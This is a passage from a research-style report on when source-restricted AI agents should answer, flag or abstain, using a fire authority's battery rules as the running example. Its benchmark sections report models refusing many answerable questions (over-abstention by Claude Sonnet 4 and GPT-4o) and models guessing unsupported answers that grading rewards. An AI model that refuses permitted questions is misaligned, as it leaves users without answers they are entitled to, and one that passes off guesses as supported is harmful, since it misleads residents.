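A version of McGrew's method can show how strongly silence suggests that no restriction exists. Suppose that, before any search, there is a 0.30 chance that the authority restricts batteries on enclosed balconies. Let *c* be the chance that the corpus contains the restriction if it exists, and *r* the chance that retrieval finds it if the corpus contains it. If the restriction exists, the agent will find it with probability *cr* and find nothing, which is silence, with probability 1 − *cr*. If there is no restriction, silence has a probability of about 1.

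Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a restriction exists after the agent has found nothing:

P(restriction | silence) = 0.30(1 − *cr*) / [0.30(1 − *cr*) + 0.70]

With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the result is about 0.11. Among 1,000 questions like the resident's, a restriction exists in 300, and the agent finds it in 216 of those and misses it in 84. The agent also finds nothing in the other 700, where no restriction exists. That makes 784 cases in which it finds nothing, and a restriction exists in 84 of them, or about 11%.

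| Situation | *c* | *r* | Chance of silence if a restriction exists | Chance of a restriction after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered field, ordinary search | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Well-covered field, near-complete search | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Well-covered field, weak search | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| New field, ordinary search | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| New field, perfect search | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

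All the inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. When the field is new or the search is weak, silence provides little evidence that no restriction exists, because the chance of one falls only from 0.30 to about 0.25. Better searching helps a lot when the corpus is good, but when the corpus is thin, even a perfect search lowers the chance only to 0.23. The operator would then do better to add documents or send the resident to the authority.

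Searches of the same index in similar words tend to miss the same things, so repeating a search helps less than an independent search would. Five searches for "balcony" may all miss a clause on "glazed loggias". If a second search had an independent 0.8 chance of finding the rule, the two together would have a 0.96 chance, and the probability of a restriction would fall from 0.11 to just under 0.06. An *r* of 0.98 is much more plausible for an agent that reads the whole rulebook.

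The starting probability matters too. Someone who knows that the authority bans batteries in bedrooms and on escape routes might put the chance of a balcony restriction at 0.70 before searching. With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, silence would lower it only to about 0.40, which is far too high for the agent to tell her there is no rule.

An agent that fills gaps from memory, as some of the products in the first section did, will often produce a rule when it should have reported finding none. The formula ignores this, but it still gives the correct weight for the remaining silences if the agent does this equally often whether it missed a real rule or there was none to find, because the effect then cancels out.

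A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows *c* and *r*. Lange saw the same problem in history, where an event may be the only one of its kind, with no track record for calculating a probability. Unlike a historian, an operator can at least estimate *r* by picking rules it knows are in the corpus, writing questions about them in ordinary users' words, and counting how often the agent finds the rule. Estimating *c* takes more work. One way is to collect rules that the authority's staff have cited in letters and phone calls and check how many are in the corpus.

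Either figure can mislead if the operator averages it over the whole corpus. An authority that has regulated gas boilers for fifty years and home batteries for two might have an excellent *c* on average but a poor one for batteries. Users are also more likely to ask about things the rules do not clearly cover, so a test of common questions will probably make the agent look better than it is.

### Complete registers and incomplete guidance

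Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1970s while designing databases that could answer questions by logical deduction. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline's records. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a user will conclude that the flight does not connect them. That conclusion does not follow logically from the missing entry alone. It also requires what Reiter named the closed-world assumption, the premise that any fact the database does not prove is false. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that the database neither proves nor disproves is unknown.

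Reiter illustrated the difference with a table of four teachers and three students, in which teacher *a* teaches students A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. Under the open-world assumption, we cannot name anyone who does not teach B, because nothing in the table rules out that *c* and *d* teach B too. Under the closed-world assumption, *c* and *d* do not teach B. The closed-world assumption also saves space, because the designer has to record only the four true pairs of teacher and student out of twelve possible ones.

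*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule for drawing such conclusions, under which a program may infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached this way follows from a "completed" version of the database, which treats the recorded ways for something to be true as the only ways. For instance, if the records contain two routes to qualifying as an installer, the completed database rules out a third.

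Retrieval-augmented agents do not meet Clark's condition, because they read only a few passages and so have not tried every possible proof. A program that checks every row of a register does meet it, at least for simple questions about who or what is on the register.

Reiter wrote that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. Lange's requirement that the author meant to list everything is much the same condition. A complete register can satisfy it. Suppose the fire authority keeps a list of licensed battery installers, and nobody is legally licensed until the authority adds their name. An agent with a current copy can tell the resident that her cousin is not licensed, because he is not on the list. A copy from last month would leave some doubt.

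Guidance is different because its authors cover only the cases that come up often or that they happen to think of, and leave the rest to judgment. If an agent applied the closed-world assumption to the battery rules, it would conclude that the authority does not restrict batteries on balconies or verandas, or in houseboats or caravans, even though the drafters may not have considered any of these places.

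Some statements in guidance can also make the assumption lead to a contradiction. Suppose a building's fire plan requires each flat to keep either the balcony or the hallway clear as an escape route, but does not specify which. The agent cannot prove that the balcony is the escape route, so it concludes that the balcony is not. It rejects the hallway for the same reason, which leaves the flat with no escape route, contrary to the plan. Reiter found the same flaw in databases containing "either/or" statements. He proved that it cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are roughly plain facts and "if this, then that" rules with a single conclusion. Many registers take that form, but official prose often does not.

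Some documents are complete on one point and incomplete on others. The battery rules might contain a full table of approved battery models and a few paragraphs of general advice about where to put them. An agent could conclude that a model missing from the table is not approved, yet still treat whether batteries are allowed on balconies as unknown if the advice doesn't mention them. But it should look for a statement that the table is complete rather than assume so because it is a table.

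### From no rule to permission

An agent that finds no rule may conclude that no rule exists only if, given the corpus and the search, it would probably have found a rule if there were one. The resident also wants to conclude that she may put the battery on her balcony. That requires a premise about how the rules work, which searching for a balcony clause will not supply.

Rules that don't mention balconies can still permit or forbid a battery there, depending on their wording. If they begin, "Batteries may be installed anywhere except in the following places," the resident may install one on her balcony. If they begin, "Batteries may be installed only in the following places," she may not. An agent that treated silence as permission would get the second version wrong.

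Silence also counts against an explicit permission as much as against a restriction. If the authority had published a clause allowing batteries on balconies, the agent would probably have found that too. With the same *c*, *r* and starting probability, the calculation gives the same result. So finding nothing cannot by itself favour "allowed" over "forbidden". The agent also needs a default rule, such as the principle that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, and a reason to believe it applies. Judges, who may have a duty to decide a case despite a gap in the law, rely on such defaults. If a chatbot finds no default in its sources, it can leave the question open.

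Even if the fire authority would let the resident install the battery, her lease might forbid it, her insurer might refuse to cover it, and the building's owner might have rules about anything fixed to the outside wall. An agent restricted to one authority's documents can tell her only about that authority's rules.

### From no rule to safety

To conclude that the battery is safe, the resident would also need to assume that the authority would have restricted batteries on balconies if they were dangerous. This is a new argument from silence, and it depends on what the authority knows about fires and whether it is willing to act. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) defends this type of reasoning under certain conditions. One of its examples is the thought that there is no good reason to believe that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous. The strength of such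 an argument depends heavily on whether anyone has looked for a reason.

Extending the earlier figures shows how much weaker this conclusion is. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that batteries on enclosed balconies are dangerous. If they are, there is a 0.6 chance that the authority has restricted them, and if they are safe, it has not. The chance of a restriction is then 0.30, as before. With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, finding nothing lowers the chance of a restriction from 0.30 to 0.11, but the chance of danger only from 0.50 to 0.36. Even if the authority confirmed by phone that it had no restriction, the chance of danger would still be about 0.29.

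An authority may also keep quiet about a danger it suspects. Madsen and Yousefi suggest that a source's silence often reflects conflicting motives. Officials who worry about balcony fires might still hold back a rule because they are waiting for test results, or because manufacturers would challenge it in court. The 0.6 in the example would then be too high, and the absence of a rule would be even weaker evidence of safety.

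To answer that question, the agent needs evidence about batteries and fire, such as test results, incident reports or the manufacturer's instructions on heat and damp. If its allowlist excludes all of these, it can tell the resident that it found no balcony rule, but it has no basis for saying the balcony is safe.

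## When is it better to abstain than to answer?

An agent that finds no rule on balconies can usually still produce a likely answer, for example by judging that the bedroom rule probably extends to balconies or by recalling what fire authorities elsewhere have decided. Whether it should give that answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, offers a way to weigh the two.

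### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 and 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. The machine should give its most likely answer if the probability that that answer is right exceeds a threshold, and otherwise reject the character. A clerk then has to read it, which costs less than a misreading would. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this rule and how the rates of errors and rejections depend on each other. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that the rule minimises the expected cost.

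Whether a system should answer depends on the penalties for abstaining and for making an error. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error, so the system should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. It doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because it should answer in both cases.

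For a question-answering agent, it is easier to think in points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *k*, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *k* is 1 and the agent should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *k* = 9 it is 90%. The example with a threshold of 0.8 has *k* = 4.

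### The flagged answer as a third choice

The agent can also answer and flag what the sources do not support. The flag makes a correct answer less useful, because the reader has to do some checking before relying on it. It also makes a wrong answer less harmful, because some readers will check and find the mistake.

Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 9 if wrong, a flagged answer earns 0.6 if right and loses 2 if wrong, and abstaining scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is 10*p* − 9 for a plain answer and 2.6*p* − 2 for a flagged one.

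| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Flagged answer | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −3.00 | −0.44 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0 | Flag |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0 | Flag |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 | Answer plainly |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0 | Answer plainly |

A flagged answer is better than abstaining when *p* is above 2/2.6, or about 0.77, and a plain answer is better than a flagged one when *p* is above 7/7.4, or about 0.95. Without the flagged option, the agent would abstain up to 0.90 and answer plainly above that. Flagging therefore replaces abstentions between about 0.77 and 0.90, and plain answers between 0.90 and about 0.95.

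Abstaining usually has a downside, since the resident may wait a week for the fire authority to call back, or give up and guess. If abstaining scores −0.5, flagging becomes worthwhile at 1.5/2.6, or about 0.58. The upper threshold stays at 0.95 because it depends only on the difference between the two kinds of answer.

The calculation also assumes that readers notice the flag. If they ignored it, a wrong flagged answer would do nearly as much harm as a wrong plain one. Flagging is not the best choice at any probability once a wrong flagged answer does 5.4 points of harm, assuming the other payoffs are unchanged and abstaining again scores zero.

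### Who should set the payoffs?

These payoffs are invented, and different ones would give different thresholds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical for a general test of language models to match its penalties to real harms, which depend on the question, the application and the users. This is easier for the operator of a single agent, who knows the application and can find out about the users.

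The operator shouldn't set the payoffs alone, though. It takes the blame for wrong answers, while users bear most of the harm from abstentions, so it has a reason to make the agent too cautious. For the battery agent, the fire authority's inspectors would know what happens when people put batteries in the wrong place, and its phone staff would know how long callers wait and how many give up. Residents should also have a say, and publishing the payoffs would let them object. If the model chose payoffs case by case, its decisions would be very hard to check.

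Different wrong answers may need different penalties. If the agent wrongly tells the resident that a balcony battery is allowed, there could be a fire, whereas if it wrongly tells her that one is forbidden, she loses the use of a battery. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong yes and 1 for a wrong no, the agent would need to be 90% sure before saying yes but only 50% sure before saying no.

Errors in the estimated probabilities are another reason to use several thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates are wrong, and that separate thresholds for different classes did better on remote-sensing images. An operator whose agent is overconfident about batteries but not about boilers could likewise set a higher confidence threshold for questions about batteries.

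### Answer rate against selective risk

Raising the threshold for answering usually makes the agent's answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Moon (2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) measured both on 500 short factual questions, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability that the answer was correct, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold.

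| Threshold | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% |

Most answers that pass a threshold of 0.5 have a higher probability than 0.5, so the threshold doesn't mean that half the answers are wrong. But reducing these models' error rate from 29% to 11% meant giving up more than nine-tenths of the answers. Today's leading models have far more factual knowledge and would answer many more questions at each threshold, although they face the same kind of trade-off.

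El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied systems that are not allowed any errors. Their strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the number of possible rules is finite, the system can answer nearly everything once it has seen enough examples. If it is infinite, the system must in some cases decline every question to be sure of avoiding errors. An operator who insists on near-perfect accuracy may therefore get an agent that hardly ever answers.

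### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator may find it easier to set an acceptable error rate than to assign a numerical penalty to errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers both approaches and a third, in which the operator requires a certain answer rate and minimises errors at that rate.

To find the lowest threshold that keeps errors within a limit, the operator needs to run the agent on a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers. The operator also needs a safety margin, because the agent might do better on the sample by luck than it will on later questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm that searches for a threshold at which selective risk, the error rate on the questions answered, stays below a chosen target with a chosen high probability.

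Conformal methods can use a smaller margin, in return for a guarantee that holds only on average. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a model answer each question several times and count how many of its other responses agree with the one it would give. The model abstains if the count is below a threshold. With *n* calibration questions and an error limit of α, they choose the lowest threshold at which

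(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 499 calibration questions and a 5% limit, the agent may give at most 24 wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, even giving no wrong answers would not be enough to show that the agent meets the limit.

The guarantee is that the agent has at most a 5% chance of answering the next question wrongly. This holds even if the model is bad at judging its own confidence, although such a model will have to abstain more. The calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pool.

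This 5% is a share of all questions, including those the agent declines. An agent that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong would meet the limit, but its users would be right not to trust it. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore try to guarantee the accuracy of the answers users receive. On average across six datasets, only 75% of their method's answers were correct.

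Selective risk is harder to guarantee because it can rise as the threshold rises. A higher threshold never adds wrong answers, but it may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) examines one published guarantee and finds that exchangeability alone does not justify it. The threshold is fitted to the calibration questions, so it may suit them better than the next question. In the paper's artificial counterexample, the method exceeded its risk limit only slightly.

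Even a sound guarantee may be a poor guide to a particular agent or question. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) states that its error limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with one unlucky set can exceed it. The limit is also an average over questions, so an agent with a 5% error rate overall might have a rate of 1% on questions about garages and 40% on questions about balconies.

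### When users ask different questions

A calibration set written from the official documents leaves out questions that the documents don't answer, as the neurology study's test did. Users ask those questions too, so their questions are not exchangeable with the calibration set and the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose an agent gives wrong answers to 2% of the questions its corpus covers and 30% of those it doesn't. If the corpus doesn't cover 10% of the calibration questions, the overall error rate is 4.8%, just within a 5% limit. If it doesn't cover 40% of users' questions, the same agent's error rate is 13.2%.

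*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the increase can't exceed a measure of how much the new population of questions differs from the old one. In this example the bound is 30 percentage points, while the actual increase is 8.4. A bound that loose is of little practical use, and the operator would have to know what users will ask to calculate it.

Moon's experiments show the same problem with real questions. With a threshold of 0.75 calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions, which Moon had sampled evenly from popular to obscure subjects. They scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every PopQA question.

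An agent can also be too cautious if its threshold for answering was calibrated on harder questions than the ones it receives. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), models with a threshold calibrated on hard questions declined every easy question. With a threshold calibrated on easy questions, they answered every easy question, with an average error rate of 0.8%.

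Methods designed to cope with such changes have had mixed results. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical questions so that their difficulty changed over time. Two standard methods exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten runs, while the paper's own method never exceeded its limit. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), the best rules failed 2 or 3 of 27 tests with a 10% limit, and no rule avoided every failure while answering a useful share of questions. The paper recommends measuring errors again for each deployment.

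If the operator knows how users' questions differ from the calibration set, it can reweight the set. In the example above, each uncovered question would get a weight of 4 and each covered one a weight of 2/3. With 500 calibration questions, the 50 uncovered ones would then carry 40% of the total weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights like these may require a larger sample. Reweighting cannot make up for a type of question that is missing from the set. It is safer to calibrate on a random sample of real users' questions, and to do so again when the rules or the users change.

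### Confidence is not official support

Selective prediction depends on how likely an answer is to be right, while a source restriction depends on whether official sources support it. Wen and colleagues' survey makes similar distinctions, with separate tests for whether a question is answerable, whether the model is confident, and whether a response fits human values. In their framework, a system that scores zero on any of these tests should abstain completely, however well it does on the others.

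An answer can have official support and still be wrong, as the CDC's page on vaccines showed. A harder case is when a model is 95% sure of an answer from memory but the corpus does not contain it. With the payoffs above, a plain answer is worth 0.50, a flagged answer 0.47 and abstaining 0, so the plain answer has the highest value even though no official source supports it.

There is a reasonable argument for giving that answer. Suppose the resident asks whether her type of battery tolerates frost, and the rules don't mention frost. If the model's confidence is accurate, 95 out of 100 such answers will be right. If the agent declines, she may ask an unrestricted chatbot or rely on a neighbour. Operators restrict sources to make answers more trustworthy, so it seems perverse to use the restriction to withhold an answer that is very probably right.

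But the 95% may be an overestimate. If the operator measured the model's confidence mainly on questions that the documents cover, the figure may not hold for questions they don't cover, which are often newer or more unusual. The agent should flag the answer if the true figure is 85% and abstain if it is 75%.

The model's errors also tend to affect many people at once. If it is wrong about frost, it will probably be wrong for every resident who asks about it, and they will have no cited source to check the answer against.

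A question about the rules themselves may have no correct answer. If the fire authority has never decided whether balconies are allowed, a model's 95% confidence that they are may come from another authority's rules or from a prediction of what this one would decide, neither of which is a rule of this authority.

Another reason to abstain is that users who have been told that every answer comes from official sources will read an answer without a caveat as official. If the agent answers some questions from memory, users have to check every answer, including those with good sources.

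We can add this to the calculation by subtracting a penalty *d* from the value of any answer without official support, right or wrong. At 95% confidence, abstaining becomes the best choice once *d* exceeds 0.5. If *d* is 1 or more, even an answer that is certain to be right isn't worth giving. An absolute restriction makes sense only if the operator thinks breaking the promise is that harmful or doesn't trust the model's confidence at all.

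The case for keeping to the restriction seems stronger when the operator has promised official sources only. The operator could instead change the promise and allow answers flagged as coming from the model's general knowledge. At 95% confidence, a flagged answer is worth only 0.03 less than a plain one, so hiding the lack of support gains very little. Emergencies are different because someone could die if the agent abstains. If the resident says her battery is smoking, the agent should tell her to get out and call the fire service, and the operator should put that advice in the corpus beforehand.

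Even with a better measure of confidence, an agent still has to check separately whether a passage it retrieved supports its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) presents a measure for agents that search. It involves rerunning parts of an agent's work with reworded queries, prompts to reconsider what it found, and checks on its final answer, then counting how often the agent reaches the same answer. This captures retrieval errors that other measures miss, and it improved abstention scores by about 5%. But a model that recalls the same unsupported answer every time would also look confident. The next section covers how well models can check whether a passage supports an answer.

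### Why grading encourages guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's rule this means *k* = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, since developers tune models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Access to documents does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

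The team's newer paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can discourage developers from reducing errors. In its experiment, four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a one-point penalty for each error, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

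Their remedy is to state the scoring in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" scores zero. This turns Chow's rule into an instruction. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of three or nine points, all of them scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

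Moon tested whether smaller open models follow such instructions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they abstained.

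Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can be trained to follow explicit confidence targets. Moon had less success with one small model. After training on two thresholds, it answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions as the threshold became more lenient, as it should. But when asked to keep replies short, it still answered 93% of questions at a threshold where it had answered very few. Larger models may do better. Until an operator has tested its own model, it would be safer to apply the threshold in software outside the model.

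Guessing also has causes other than test scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in training and to AI judges, which may favour confident, detailed answers over accurate ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading account alongside a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. These explanations are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' account, but they suggest that better grading would reduce guessing without ending it.

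An operator can create the same incentive in its own tests. Suppose the corpus answers 80 of 100 test questions. One agent answers those 80 correctly and abstains on the rest. Another also answers the 80 correctly but guesses on the other 20 and gets 5 of them right. On accuracy, the guesser scores 85 and the abstainer 80. With a nine-point penalty for each error, the guesser scores −50 and the abstainer still scores 80. But the guesser still gets credit for five answers that no official source supported. If the operator counts those as errors too, as a source restriction requires, the guesser's score falls to −100.

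## Do language models notice that their sources lack the answer, and what helps them to?

To abstain when its sources lack the answer, an agent must first notice that none of the passages it retrieved answers the question, even if they are all on topic.

In tests, language models from 2024 and 2025 often failed to notice that their documents lacked the answer, and they answered many such questions anyway. Clear instructions help, and a separate check of the passages probably helps more. But each remedy also loses some correct answers, and an operator has to count those too.

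### Removing the answer on purpose

Testing this ability requires questions that the documents definitely don't answer. Writing them by hand is slow, because someone has to search the whole corpus to be sure each answer is absent. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) offers a quicker method, leave-one-out, and free software that implements it, KnowOrNot.

The software splits the documents into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into separate facts and writes a question and answer for each fact. Filters discard questions that are too similar to others in keywords or meaning, so that each remaining question should depend on one fact alone. For each test, the software removes the fact a question depends on, gives the model under test some or all of the other facts, and asks the question, which the model should decline to answer.

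An operator could do this with the battery rules by removing the rule on lofts and asking whether a battery may go in a loft. The rules on garages and bedrooms would remain, so the model would face much the same situation as with the balcony question. Someone should check a sample of the questions, though, because the filters can miss a fact that implies the answer. If another rule barred batteries from every space without a smoke alarm, the loft question might still have an answer.

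Foo and colleagues used the method to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions on Singapore's policies for immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They tested one model, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked it to cite sources and indicate when it found nothing relevant. In the strict prompt, they told it to rely only on the documents and abstain if the information was missing. In the narrator prompt, they presented the documents as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion. The table shows how often the model abstained, which it should have done every time.

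| Facts given to the model | Basic prompt | Strict prompt | Narrator prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| All the remaining facts | 27% | 49% | 32% |
| The five most similar to the question | 40% | 61% | 38% |
| The five most similar to a draft answer | 39% | 60% | 39% |

The strict prompt raised the model's abstention rate by about 20 percentage points whenever it had documents. The model also abstained more often with five facts than with all of them, perhaps because a longer list contains more facts that look like an answer.

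Even in the best case, GPT-4o answered 130 of the 331 questions. An AI judge tuned to agree with human reviewers rated only 43 of those answers at least partly correct. So GPT-4o gave mostly wrong answers to about a quarter of all the questions.

Any attempt to provide information counted as a failure to abstain, even if the information was accurate. This matters for a public service because a reply that gave the rules for garages and bedrooms, and explained that there was none for balconies, might also have counted as a failure. An operator that wants such replies can write its own scoring criteria in KnowOrNot.

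### Answering without any documents

The 2% in the table suggests that a model with no documents will answer almost anything. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, found the same with newer models. They generated 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website, GOV.UK, and tested 11 models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on samples of them without providing any documents.

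Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.6%. Some of the true rates may be zero, because the program that detected abstentions also mislabelled about 0.7% of ordinary answers as abstentions.

The models hardly ever admitted that they didn't know. That is not a failure in itself, since every question had an answer on GOV.UK and the models had probably seen much of the site in training. Without examples to guide them, their average scores for accuracy and completeness ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1, but the scores varied widely between questions.

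Without documents, GPT-4o did much worse on Singapore's policies, and only 24% of its answers were even partly correct. The two studies measured accuracy differently, but the models seem to answer about as readily when their memory of a government's policies is poor as when it is good. If an agent limited to official sources skips its search or ignores the results, it is therefore unlikely to abstain just because its memory is poor.

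### Noticing a problem and naming it

A passage can fail to support an answer even when nothing is missing from it. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested six kinds of problem:

- The question or passage is ambiguous.
- The passage contradicts itself, for example by giving two different figures for a company's revenue.
- The passage leaves out something essential, such as the name of the chief executive the question asks about.
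- The question rests on a false premise, such as a company's non-existent "Mars division".
- The passage has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
- The question asks for an opinion or prediction, but the passage contains only facts.

The researchers began with questions that leading models could answer correctly, then had language models introduce these problems using 176 written recipes. Each problem came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, so a model that refused everything would do badly. The researchers kept an altered question only if every model that checked it approved. A human expert reviewed 180 questions from each of the two test sets and accepted about nine in ten.

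The test covered more than 30 models. Each had to answer the question or choose a code for the problem, and a refusal counted as accurate only if the code was right. With a single passage, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored highest, with 73.0% of refusals accurate. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 47.4%. The multi-document scores are probably the better guide to how a source-restricted agent would perform, since it usually works from several passages.

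These scores understate how often the models noticed that something was wrong. In the single-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the right problem just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so it caught most of the problems largely by refusing so often.

Missing information was the easiest problem for models to identify, which is encouraging for the balcony question. But models also applied that label to other problems, especially ambiguous questions and passages with the wrong level of detail, which could mislead users. Suppose the fire authority has one rule for open balconies and another for enclosed ones, and a resident doesn't mention which she has. The agent should ask her. If it reports that the rules don't cover balconies, she has no reason to supply the detail that would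 get her an answer.

More capable models may not fix this automatically. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the Qwen 1.5 family, refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size, even though the 7-billion-parameter models were far better at answering than the 4-billion-parameter ones. The type of training mattered more. In the OLMo 2 family, models trained on pairs of better and worse responses refused more accurately at every size than models trained only to imitate good responses.

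### Declining too often

GPT-4o's excessive refusals are an example of over-abstention, which only a test that includes answerable questions can detect. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking 54 questions both with passages containing the answers and without them, which made the questions unanswerable. They wrote the questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They also added six questions with contradictory or incomplete passages, and translated the whole set into English.

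They tested 15 models, telling each to answer from the passages and to state when it could not. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Abstained when it should (Japanese / English) | Abstained when it should have answered (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 95% / 97% | 15% / 37% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 90% / 93% | 4% / 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 80% / 88% | 0% / 9% |
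| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 78% / 87% | 4% / 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 60% / 83% | 20% / 22% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining on unanswerable questions, but it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English. GPT-5 abstained nearly as well and wrongly declined only five answerable questions, so a model can be good at noticing gaps without being nearly as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did badly on both measures. With so few questions, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

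Splitting documents into passages caused some of the over-abstention. When a table was too long for one passage, nearly every model failed to find the right figure in the pieces, and many abstained even though it was there. An operator whose rules include long tables can avoid this by keeping each table whole. The Icelandic archive's disclaimers, which appeared even on answers that satisfied reviewers, may be a milder form of the same excessive caution.

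GPT-5 was the newest model in this test, and today's leading models are considerably stronger. But the Google product that nearly always answered without support in the first section's comparison ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than GPT-5. An operator should therefore test the model it plans to use rather than rely on older models' scores or a newer model's general ability.

### Telling the model to abstain

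The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Each model received the same questions with three kinds of passage sets. The first contained the answer, and the second was on topic but lacked it. For the third, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and added four passages without the answer.

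When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered no more than 1% of the questions whose answers were missing. Surprisingly, GPT-4o, a far more capable model, answered 39% of the PolicyBench questions under a strict prompt.

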